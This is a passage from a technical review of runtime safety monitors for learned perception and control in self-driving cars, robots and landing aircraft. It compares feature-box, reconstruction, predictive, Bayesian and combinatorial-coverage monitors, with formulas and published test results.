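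A monitor can copy the vector from one of the final layers and compare it with vectors from the training images. The detector doesn't need retraining, which matters when a supplier doesn't allow changes to it.

### Boxes around familiar features

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, describe a monitor that makes this comparison with range checks. BAM stands for box abstraction-based monitor. It uses 1,024 features per object, and its developers build it as follows:

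1. They run the detector on its training images and store the vector of each object it detects with enough confidence, sorted by the class it assigned.
2. They divide each class into clusters of similar vectors, using an algorithm called k-means. The number of clusters is the number of vectors divided by a target size, for which they tried values from 100 to 300.
3. They put a tight box around each cluster by recording the lowest and highest value of every feature.
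4. They enlarge the boxes until the monitor accepts 95% of the known objects.

During operation, the monitor accepts a detection of class $y$ if its vector $z$ lies in at least one of that class's boxes:

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}_y = \bigcup_{j} \{z : a_{ji} \le z_i \le b_{ji} \text{ for every feature } i\},$$

where $a_{ji}$ and $b_{ji}$ are the limits of box $j$ for feature $i$.

Clusters let BAM reject a novel combination of features even though it compares each feature with its limits separately. Suppose a network had two features, and pedestrians seen from the front gave the vectors (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9), while pedestrians seen from the side gave (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). One box around all four vectors would accept (0.85, 0.85), because each value is in range. Separate boxes for the front and side views would both reject it, because no pedestrian in the training images had high values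 of both features.

Each box still has the usual weakness of range checks. The box for front views accepts (0.3, 0.8), which combines values from two vectors but never occurred itself. Smaller clusters leave less room for such mixtures, but their boxes also reject more ordinary objects, so the developers must enlarge the boxes further to reach 95%.

A novel combination of driving conditions also does not always produce a novel combination of features. At Q1 (100 km/h in 18 mm/h of rain), the rain looks much like the heavy rain in the validated conditions C and D, and speed hardly shows in a single image, except as blur. A feature monitor could easily accept Q1 because the other cars look familiar, even though the vehicle may be going too fast to stop in time.

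### Tests on unknown objects

Wu and colleagues trained detectors on two collections of road images, BDD100K and KITTI. They then showed them pictures from three general collections, which were meant to contain none of the classes the detectors knew. They compared BAM with VOS, a 2022 method that modifies the detector and its training and assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster. Both monitors had to accept 95% of known objects. The table gives the share of unknown objects that each still accepted, as a range over the three collections. (The paper calls this the false positive rate, but it corresponds to missed exits.)

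| Road images | Backbone | VOS | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 42–54% | 31–48% |
| BDD100K | ResNet-101 | 21–46% | 9–32% |
| BDD100K | RegNetX | 34–47% | 27–48% |
| KITTI | ResNet-50 | 8–19% | 2–5% |
| KITTI | ResNet-101 | 2–15% | 3–9% |
| KITTI | RegNetX | 5–15% | 5–10% |

BAM did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but on BDD100K it could still miss nearly half of the unknown objects. The detectors themselves were much less accurate on BDD100K than on KITTI, so their features may separate objects less clearly there.

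The monitor adds little processing time. In a demanding case, with 7,000 boxes for cars and 1,000 proposed regions in the image, it increased the time from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 25 centimetres in the extra 9 milliseconds.

All of these tests concern semantic shifts, so they don't show how BAM responds to a familiar car in fog. Pictures that should contain only unknown objects can also include a known one, such as a car, and a monitor that correctly accepts the car gets a worse score. Wu and colleagues removed such pictures from one collection by hand.

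A year later, some of the same researchers recalibrated the benchmarks and fine-tuned the detector itself instead of relying only on a filter (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*). They used a detector from the YOLO family, which is designed for speed. Fine-tuning it and adding a filter reduced hallucinations, where the system reports an unknown object as a known one, by 88% on BDD100K. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) also trains with artificial unknown objects. These methods make the detector less likely to label a moose as a car, but the vehicle still needs to detect that something is in the road.

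### Comparing an image with a reconstruction

A monitor can avoid the detector's features by using a second network. An autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code and then tries to rebuild it as $\hat{x}$. Its developers train it on familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. With $m$ pixel values, the score is the average squared error:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

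Dario and colleagues place the fast ICCPS detector for computer-controlled physical systems, from the previous section, among the methods that use autoencoders. Conformal calibration can set the threshold for the reconstruction score from held-out familiar images, just as it does for distances and affinities. Reconstruction can miss some unfamiliar images because they are easy to rebuild. For example, thick fog can turn a complicated street into a smooth grey picture.

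*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* applies a similar idea to single objects. It uses an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to redraw the area around a detected object according to the detector's label. If the detector has labelled a moose as a horse, the generator draws a horse, and the difference from the original suggests that the label is wrong. The generator was trained for a different task from the detector, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. But these generators usually need many steps to produce one image, which is a serious drawback for a vehicle that must process several images a second.

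### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the software that finds a runway in camera images. They classify monitors by what they look at:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the operating conditions satisfy the declared limits.
- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data before the network processes it.
- An "out-of-model-scope" monitor looks for signs of error in the network's features or output.

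Under this scheme, BAM and most other methods that researchers call OOD detectors belong in the last group, because they can't distinguish an unusual image from a network error on an ordinary one. Either can produce an unusual feature vector.

The network was a small YOLO detector trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The ODD monitor applied separate limits to the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor did the same for the four image properties from DLR's drone. The third monitor used boxes like BAM's, but the team built them only from correct detections. This is an improvement because BAM's boxes also include the detector's confident mistakes on the training images, so BAM may treat similar mistakes as familiar.

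The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, where an error means a missed runway, a false detection or a rectangle that matches the runway too poorly. Dividing the published rates gives the following results:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 23% | 20% | 22% |
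| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Feature boxes | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If a monitor flagged images at random, the network would have made errors on about 20% of them. The ODD limits and the image properties barely improved on that. The boxes did clearly better, which is good evidence that features contain information about errors that the other two monitors lack. Together the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, because they mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

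These rates measure the ODD monitor against the network's errors rather than the declared limits it enforces. The image-property monitor was also deliberately simple, and one that tests the four properties together might do better.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar conditions

The same team then altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, without changing the recorded position and attitude. The ODD monitor therefore couldn't detect the changes. The results for the other two monitors were very different from before:

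| Images | Network's error rate | Properties: wrong / correct results rejected | Boxes: wrong / correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Strong random noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

Under strong noise, the network was wrong on four out of five images. The boxes rejected only 6% of those errors but 46% of the correct results, so the network was more likely to be right when this monitor flagged its output than when it did not.

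This may be partly because the boxes test only what the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing, so there is no feature vector to reject. A rule that requires a runway to be visible during an approach could catch this failure, and the possible monitors that Dario and colleagues list include checks for objects that suddenly disappear.

The other explanation is more fundamental. Let $f$ be the part of the network that produces the features. If two images $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

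$$f(x) = f(x'),$$

every monitor that uses only $f$ must treat them alike, whatever shape it draws around the familiar vectors. Training encourages such matches, because a good detector ignores whatever doesn't affect its answer. A pedestrian on black ice is still a pedestrian, so a well-trained pedestrian detector should produce much the same features on ice as on dry asphalt. Its monitor may then accept the scene even though the car can't stop.

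Monitors can also flag changes that have little effect on the network's accuracy. Medium fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 26%, but the image-property monitor rejected 79% of the images that the network still handled correctly. These rejections are false alarms only if the monitor is meant to predict the network's errors, because the declared ODD excludes fog.

There is evidence that a network's features respond to some changed conditions. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, measured how far a YOLO detector's features lay from those of its training images. In simulated streets, with and without added noise, the detector generally performed worse as this distance grew. The thesis included no tests on real roads, and the clearest outliers were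 unrelated pictures of animals, which are much easier to recognise as outliers than a slightly unusual street.

The box result for landing doesn't show that every feature monitor fails on noise. Dario and colleagues took their features from the last layer before the output, where little may remain of the image's appearance. An earlier layer might retain more information about noise but also react to more harmless changes.

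### A monitor's own domain

Another objection is that a monitor that learns its boxes or its autoencoder from data needs an ODD of its own, because it is a machine-learning component too. EASA's definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues at DLR adopt, applies to any such component. In their work on choosing between data sources, they add that sensors and controllers also have conditions outside which they can't operate safely. If the developers build a second learned monitor to enforce the first monitor's ODD, the second monitor needs one as well.

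In the landing experiment, the boxes were useful on clear synthetic images but misleading on very noisy ones, so the monitor's own domain includes clear images but not strong noise. Testing the monitor only on clear images would not have revealed this limit.

Proponents can reply that the chain needn't continue, because developers can specify and test a learned monitor like any other component. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for components that estimate a network's uncertainty. Developers collect the requirements, turn them into measurable acceptance criteria, choose a suitable method, and test it systematically for weaknesses. The tests focus on safety-critical situations and on the transition from familiar to unfamiliar data, where the monitor matters most.

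This is a good answer to the demand for an endless series of monitors, but a monitor that takes images as input is as hard to test as the network it supervises. Sicking and colleagues accept that nobody can test such components exhaustively, because the training examples cover only a tiny fraction of all possible images.

Developers can also protect a learned monitor by running a simple rule first, as Dario and colleagues do with the image-property check. Under strong noise, that check rejected every image on which the network failed, so no errors got through despite the weakness of the boxes. But medium frosted blur changed the four measured properties too little to trigger most of the checks, and 71% of the network's errors passed both monitors.

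## Predicting unsafe behaviour instead of novelty

The monitors described so far compare current conditions with declared limits or past data. They often flag conditions that do little or no harm, as the image-property monitor for landing aircraft did in medium fog. A fifth kind of monitor predicts whether the system is about to do something unsafe, so a new condition matters only if it makes a failure more likely.

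### New conditions and dangerous ones

A condition's novelty depends on what the developers have recorded, while its danger depends on what this particular vehicle does there. Suppose a delivery robot that has only driven on grey paving reaches a street with red paving. The condition is new, but the wheels grip and the sensors work as before. The same robot has crossed a certain busy driveway 500 times, and on ten of those crossings a car had to brake hard to avoid it. A distance monitor that takes colour into account could flag the red paving but accept another crossing of the driveway, because it closely resembles 490 that went well.

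Supporters of this approach define the domain by how the system behaves. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) describes the ODD as the environment within which a driving system operates and satisfies its safety requirements. SAE International's definition refers instead to the conditions for which developers designed the system. A street where the car keeps leaving its lane could therefore belong to the ODD under SAE's definition, but not under Sun's description. Sun also objects that existing methods do not express the ODD quantitatively and offer no general way to monitor learned systems.

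### A domain defined by what happens next

Torfah and colleagues defined this idea precisely in 2022 and restate the definition in a chapter on groups of monitors in the conference proceedings *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, 2023). Their example is a car steered by a neural network that uses camera images. To meet the safety requirement, the car must stay within half a metre of the centre of its lane. The car can't measure that distance while driving, so no monitor can check the requirement directly. Instead, the monitor has to predict whether the network will keep the car in its lane from things it can observe, such as the weather, the light, the traffic, bends in the road and the state of the car.

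Let $\sigma$ be a sequence of such observations and $d$ the number of time steps to look ahead. In its strictest form, the domain is

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\sigma : \text{no run that produces } \sigma \text{ breaks the requirement within the next } d \text{ steps}\}.$$

Torfah and colleagues consider this too strict for practical use. Many different situations can produce the same observations, and one very unlikely failure among them excludes them all. They therefore look for the monitor that minimises

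$$\text{false alarms} + w \cdot \text{missed exits},$$

where $w$ sets how much worse a missed exit is. If the two errors are measured as shares of all runs, this gives a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a failure follows the observations $\sigma$. Accepting $\sigma$ costs $wp$ on average and flagging it costs $1-p$, so the monitor should flag when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

A team that considers one missed exit as bad as 99 false alarms should flag any risk above 1%.

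This domain depends on the whole system, since any component could cause the failure. A software update that changes the steering can therefore change the domain even if the roads and weather stay the same. The team would then have to retest the monitor and perhaps retrain it.

### Learning from simulated runs

To predict failures, a monitor needs examples of them, and no team wants to collect those on public roads. Torfah and colleagues use a simulator instead. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, applies a variation of their method. The procedure has six steps:

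1. The team describes its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which features such as the positions of cars can be random. Each execution of the program produces a different scene.
2. A simulator runs the system in each scene. It records what really happened as well as the signals that the vehicle could have observed.
3. Software labels each short window of observations as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the system went on to break the requirement.
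4. A learning algorithm finds a rule that predicts the label from the observable signals alone. The rule is often a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the speed above 75 km/h?"
5. The team runs new simulations and collects counterexamples, meaning cases in which the monitor missed an exit or raised a false alarm.
6. It adds the counterexamples to the training data and learns a new rule, repeating the last two steps until the monitor is good enough.

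The counterexamples focus the effort on cases where the current rule is wrong, which random sampling might rarely reach. Torfah and colleagues generate their runs with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with AI components. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) had already described how to get from modelled scenes to a learned monitor.

In the lane-keeping case study, the steering network was trained on about 99,000 images, all taken in a limited range of weather and times of day. It would therefore probably do worse in some of the simulated scenes, and the monitor was meant to learn which ones. When the monitor predicts a violation, the car can switch to a simpler, verified controller.

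Cluitmans tested decision trees on three scenarios in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. The car braked if the monitor predicted a collision. In simple scenes, very few runs ended in a collision and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex scenes, the trees fitted accidental details of the training runs, and alarms became far more common than collisions.

A high alarm rate doesn't prove that the alarms were false, because braking after a correct alarm prevents the collision that would have confirmed it. To tell whether an alarm was correct, a team would have to repeat the scene exactly with the monitor switched off, which is possible in some simulators but never on a road.

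### What the probabilistic guarantee means

Torfah and colleagues draw on a theory called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Given enough independent random runs, the theory guarantees that

$$P(L_M - L_{\text{opt}} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $L_M$ is the error of the learned monitor, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the lowest error that any monitor of the chosen type could achieve. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $\delta$ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the training runs produce a monitor whose error is within 5 percentage points of $L_{\text{opt}}$. Even the best monitor may be poor, so if the best decision tree of the permitted size is wrong 12% of the time, a monitor that is wrong 17% of the time satisfies the guarantee. The 1% is the chance of an unlucky set of training runs, not the chance of a crash.

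For a choice among $K$ possible rules, a standard result says that the number of runs $m$ is large enough if

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

With a million possible rules and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this gives about 15,300 runs. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1% raises that to about 382,000.

The more serious limitation is that $L_M$ averages over the scenes the simulator generated. Suppose one run in 200 combines high speed with heavy rain, as Q1 does. A monitor that is wrong in all of those runs loses only half a percentage point overall, so it can satisfy the guarantee even with $\varepsilon$ at 1%. The team could generate that combination more often, but only if someone thought of it. The guarantee also does not cover roads where conditions occur in different proportions from those in the simulator.

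The 2023 chapter in Katsaros and Nenzi addresses the risk that a monitor's training set is unrepresentative by chance. Torfah and colleagues learn several monitors from smaller samples instead of one from a very large sample. They then combine the monitors' outputs by voting or with an algorithm that learns from experience which monitors to trust. They prove that an upper bound on the group's risk of error falls exponentially with the number of monitors but depends only linearly on the quality of each one, so weak monitors are good enough. Larger groups also made fewer errors in their driving case study.

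If each monitor is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven only 1.2%. But monitors that learn from the same simulator will share some errors. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, all eleven may accept Q1, and the unanimous vote will look like strong evidence that Q1 is safe.

### Judging a robot by its results

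A robot's actual performance can also show that it has left its domain, without predictions from a simulator. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) aims to detect only changes that make the robot perform worse. For example, if colour and lighting don't affect how well a drone flies, changes in them should not trigger an alarm, but a more cluttered room should if it makes the drone fly worse.

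Developers give every run a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, the cost might be 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it fails. For a drone, it could depend on how close the drone came to an obstacle. They then train the robot with a method that gives an upper limit $\overline{C}$ on its average cost in environments like those used for training. This limit holds with a probability they choose, such as 99%. It equals the average cost during training plus a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of training environments grows.

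If the robot's costs after deployment clearly exceed $\overline{C}$, its environment has probably changed for the worse. Suppose that $n$ new runs have an average cost of $\hat{C}$, which is above $\overline{C}$. By a standard inequality, the chance of so bad a result in unchanged conditions is at most

$$e^{-2n(\hat{C} - \overline{C})^2},$$

provided that the limit itself holds. Take an arm that should fail in at most 10% of its attempts. If it fails in six of ten, the formula gives less than 1%, which is good evidence of a change. If it fails in three of ten, the formula gives 45%, which is no evidence at all. A failure rate of 30% would have to continue for 38 attempts before the chance fell below 5%. Large changes therefore show up quickly and small ones slowly. In between, the detector can answer that it doesn't know.

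Farid and colleagues tested their detectors in simulation and on hardware. A drone used a camera to avoid obstacles in varying wind and clutter, and a robot arm grasped objects with unfamiliar shapes or in unfamiliar positions. The detectors identified harmful changes within a handful of trials. Other detectors in the comparison also flagged changes that did not affect the task.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a monitor can separate danger from novelty, but the robot has to complete several runs first, so the monitor can't reject Q1 before the car has driven there. The method suits a warehouse arm, which makes many attempts and can drop a box without serious harm, much better than a car at 100 km/h. For a vehicle, the method would have to penalize near misses so that the monitor could learn before the first crash.

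### Shrinking the domain after a fault

A vehicle can leave its operational design domain (ODD) when one of its parts fails, even if the road and weather stay the same. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes changing the permitted domain during operation to match what the vehicle can still do. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), describes the design in more detail. The software stores a representation of the ODD and restricts it when a component degrades, so the vehicle's response can depend on which functions remain.

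The stopping-distance formula from the section on range checks shows how this could work. If a fault in a long-range sensor cuts the car's view on a dry road from 80 metres to 50, its highest safe speed drops from about 119 km/h to about 94. Condition B (110 km/h on a dry road), which the team has validated, is then outside the domain. A hull or distance monitor that measures only speed and rain would still accept B, because neither the speed nor the rain is new. With a restricted domain, the car could slow to 94 km/h and keep going.

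Colwell built a working version for the university's automated research vehicle, which is evidence that engineers can implement the idea, but not that it prevents accidents. The approach also depends on the vehicle detecting the fault and on engineers having worked out how each fault changes the conditions, such as speed and weather, in which the vehicle can drive safely. A team could instead add the health of each sensor as a variable in a novelty monitor, but would then need to test each fault in many different conditions.

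### Guesses about untested combinations

A learned predictor's weakness is that it gives an answer for every condition, even those it has no data on. Suppose a team trains one on the four validated conditions from the earlier example. All four runs were safe, so the simplest rule that fits them is "always safe", and the monitor accepts every condition, including 300 km/h in heavy rain.

Now suppose the team adds a simulated run at 110 km/h in 20 mm/h of rain, and the car crashes. A common decision-tree method, which puts each limit halfway between neighbouring examples, produces a rule that flags speeds above 75 km/h in rain above 10 mm/h. The rule flags Q1 and accepts Q2, which looks sensible, but it also accepts 110 km/h in 9 mm/h of rain. The 10 mm/h limit has no physical basis, because the team has no fast runs in rain between 0 and 20 mm/h.

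Other types of model hide the gap differently. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, give the car several steering controllers, each of which may be better in different weather or traffic. The monitor estimates the risk of each controller in the present conditions and chooses the safest. If none is safe enough, it switches to a verified fallback. For controller $c$ in conditions $x$, the estimated risk is

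$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_c \cdot x}},$$

where $\theta_c$ is a list of weights, one per variable. The monitor learns these weights by repeatedly trying a controller in some set of conditions and recording whether it broke the safety requirement. In two simulated driving scenarios, this was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also aim for a guarantee that holds in any conditions, not just on average. It limits how much riskier the chosen controller can be than the best choice. In principle, this covers Q1 as well, but only if the formula describes the real risk.

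Here is an invented example in which it doesn't. Suppose the exponent $\theta_c \cdot x$ is $-8 + 0.03 \cdot \text{speed} + 0.1 \cdot \text{rain}$. The estimated risk is then 0.9% at B and 0.8% at C. At Q1 it is 3.9%, so a monitor with a limit of 5% would accept Q1, even if no run had combined high speed with heavy rain. In this formula, a given amount of rain multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor at every speed. On a real road, rain is much more dangerous to a fast car than to a slow one. The designer could add a term for speed times rain, but someone would again have to suspect the interaction first.

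Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing ones. If the simulator gives wet roads a friction of 0.6 and the true value is 0.35, the car's highest safe speed with an 80-metre view appears to be about 110 km/h instead of 84. Every simulated run at Q1 could then end safely. More runs would only make the monitor more confident in the wrong answer, and the search for counterexamples would find nothing, because it uses the same simulator. (A novelty monitor has the same problem if the team counts simulated successes as validation.)

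### Why missing evidence can be a reason to stop

Supporters of novelty tests respond that no prediction about Q1 deserves trust until someone has tested conditions like it. Besides this statistical argument, they have one based on certification. Developers have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation of an Automated Driving System* explains that the ODD limits the scope of this case, and that the case is complete only if the vehicle will not leave its ODD. A vehicle may be safe in untested conditions, but its developers have no argument to show that it is.

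The disagreement is partly about what to assume by default. A predictor that has learned mostly from safe runs tends to treat an unknown condition as safe, while a novelty monitor treats it as unsafe. A Bayesian estimate, which starts from an initial belief and updates it with data, can move gradually from one to the other. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ safe runs and no failures the estimated risk of the next run is

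$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The estimated risk is 50% with no runs, 33% after one safe run and 1% after 98 safe runs. A lack of evidence therefore raises the estimate, and the monitor needs no separate test for novelty. However, the team still has to decide which earlier runs were similar enough to count towards $n$, which means choosing a scale and radius, as with a distance monitor.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build this kind of caution into a model of how the situation develops. In their example, an aircraft approaching a runway must abort its landing if a ground vehicle may come too close, but it has only noisy sensor readings of where the vehicles are. The model therefore contains the possible true situations, the probabilities of moving between them, and the readings each would produce. Because the team estimates the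 probabilities from a limited number of simulated runs, the model stores each as an interval. The monitor then calculates the highest risk consistent with those intervals.

Suppose a few runs suggest that a waiting truck has a 2% to 30% chance of driving onto the runway. With an alarm limit of 20%, the monitor flags the landing. After many more runs, the interval might narrow to between 9% and 11%, and the monitor would accept the landing even though the truck is no safer than before. Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings would, as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals. In their experiments, it was also safer and more accurate than monitors that learned directly from the same amount of data without such a model.

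The proof assumes that the team has listed every possible situation and every possible change between them, for instance by applying Newtonian physics. If a truck can reverse but the model contains no reversing trucks, no interval covers that movement and the estimate can be too low. The intervals therefore protect against having too few runs of a situation in the model, but a separate novelty monitor is still useful for situations the model omits.

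The simplest way to combine the two kinds of monitor is to accept a condition only when the predictor forecasts safe behaviour and the novelty monitor finds enough evidence from similar conditions. This combination misses an exit only when both monitors miss it, so it misses no more exits than the better monitor would alone. But it also keeps every false alarm from either monitor, and these add up quickly, as they did with the three monitors for the landing aircraft.

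A novelty monitor can also check the simulator. In a dissertation on automated driving, Mauritz transfers simulation results to a monitor that runs in real traffic, where it helps keep the vehicle safe in critical situations and checks whether the simulations were realistic. Mauritz applied the method to a lane-change assistant, using traffic data from German motorways. If real cars brake harder or cut in more closely than the simulated ones did, the monitor can report that the evidence behind its predictions no longer applies. For Q1, the monitor could compare the car's real braking on wet roads with the simulator's at lower speeds, where a wrong friction value would already show up without endangering anyone.

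## Which untested combinations matter and how many can be tested

Q1 is dangerous because speed and rain interact, and a team that knows this can write a conditional rule for it. Supporters of separate limits think engineers can list the important interactions in this way. Supporters of joint tests think no such list is complete, so the monitor should treat an untested combination as suspect even if nobody can explain why it might be dangerous. How burdensome that caution is depends on how many combinations there are and how many a team can test.

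### Counting combinations

If an operating domain has ten conditions, such as road type, lighting and rain, and each has five possible values, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ complete combinations. A team running one test a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to test them all.

The number of combinations to test falls sharply if failures depend on only a few conditions. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions out of ten and 25 ways to combine their values, which gives 1,125 pairs. For three conditions, there are $120 \times 125 = 15{,}000$ triples. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples at once.

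| Conditions in a group | Groups of values | Fewest tests that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The last column assumes that no two tests cover the same group, which is rarely possible. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that a real plan may need two or three times as many tests. Even so, a few hundred tests could cover every triple.

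### Coverage as a joint test

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible groups that a set of tests contains. Let $D^t$ be the groups of $t$ values that occur in the tests $D$, and $U^t$ all the groups that could occur. Then

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

Engineers mostly use this number to plan tests, but they can also use the same records for monitoring. The software stores every validated pair or triple and flags any condition that contains a pair or triple it has not stored. This method suits categories such as road type, which a convex hull handles badly.

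The size of the groups matters. Suppose a team has run four tests:

| Test | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | night | rain | normal |
| 2 | night | dry | roadworks |
| 3 | day | rain | roadworks |
| 4 | day | dry | normal |

The four tests include all 12 pairs of values, so pair coverage is 100%. The vehicle then reaches roadworks on a rainy night. A monitor that stores pairs accepts this, because the team has tested night with rain, night with roadworks, and rain with roadworks. A monitor that stores triples flags it, because no test combined all three. The combination matters because a wet road at night can reflect the warning lamps and hide the temporary lane markings, a problem that need not arise in any of the four tests.

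The triple monitor also flags a dry night on a normal road, because the team has tested only four of the eight triples. False alarms would remain a problem even with much better coverage. If 1% of the 15,000 triples were missing and the gaps were spread evenly, a randomly chosen setting of the ten conditions would have only about a 30% chance of containing no missing triples ($0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$). Real driving would trigger fewer false alarms if the tests covered the most common conditions first.

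Numerical conditions have to be divided into ranges, and the choice of boundaries can decide whether the monitor flags a situation. With speed split at 50 km/h and rain at 12 mm/h, no test is in the upper range for both, so the monitor flags Q1. It accepts Q2 (60 km/h in 10 mm/h) because Q2 falls in the same ranges as test B (110 km/h on a dry road). If the team moves the speed boundary to 30 km/h, the monitor also accepts Q1, because test C (40 km/h in heavy rain) is now in the same ranges.

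### How many factors trigger a failure

To find out how many conditions need to be tested together, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied records of software failures and counted the conditions needed to trigger each one. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives an example of a fault that needs two conditions, appearing only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2.

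Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

- In recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.
- In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.
- In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, tests of all pairs detected over 80% of the bugs that affected finding a correct plan, but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces.

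No failure in the reviewed software took a combination of more than six conditions to trigger. NIST therefore considers testing all pairs insufficient and recommends covering groups of four to six. For the ten conditions above, that would take at least 625 tests for groups of four and at least 15,625 for groups of six.

These records probably understate the number of conditions. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures may be the hardest to describe. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions may also be too rare to appear in any report. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found signs that "Mandelbugs", which are hard to reproduce, involve more factors, some of them indirect. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*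 calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

### Why vehicles may be different

Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a small number of discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Driving meets neither condition. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes road layouts, which combinatorial tests can cover systematically, from the movements of other road users, which can develop in far too many ways to test exhaustively.

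Simulated tests of Apollo, a self-driving system, show how hard it is to predict which combinations are dangerous. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that failures rarely came from one extreme value. In one scenario, Apollo failed at distances above 150 metres and modest speeds, with more than 1,482 seconds left before a predicted collision. Its path could begin to oscillate, and the swings grew until the car left its lane and hit an object such as a wall or pole. An engineer listing dangerous interactions would be unlikely to include long distances at modest speeds. A joint test of distance and speed might not help either, because those values may be common in validation, and a record of pairs doesn't show how the oscillation built up.

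Learned perception requires many tests of each combination. A conventional program with a fault in its handling of altitude and volume will usually fail each time the same two values recur, but a neural network may recognise 99 pedestrians at rainy roadworks at night and miss the next. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in those conditions, a team needs 299 successes without a failure. Repeating even the ideal plan of 125 tests 299 times would take more than 37,000 runs, and a miss rate of 1% would still be far too high for a car.

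### Coverage applied to machine learning

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted combinatorial coverage to compare two data sets, with the aim of predicting how well a model will perform on new data. Their measure is the share of groups in the new data $T$ that never occur in the training data $S$:

$$SDCC^t(T, S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}.$$

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images, then showed it 10,000 rotated images for each angle. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average pixel value, and its region on a map that an autoencoder had learned. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred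 among the upright images.

| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

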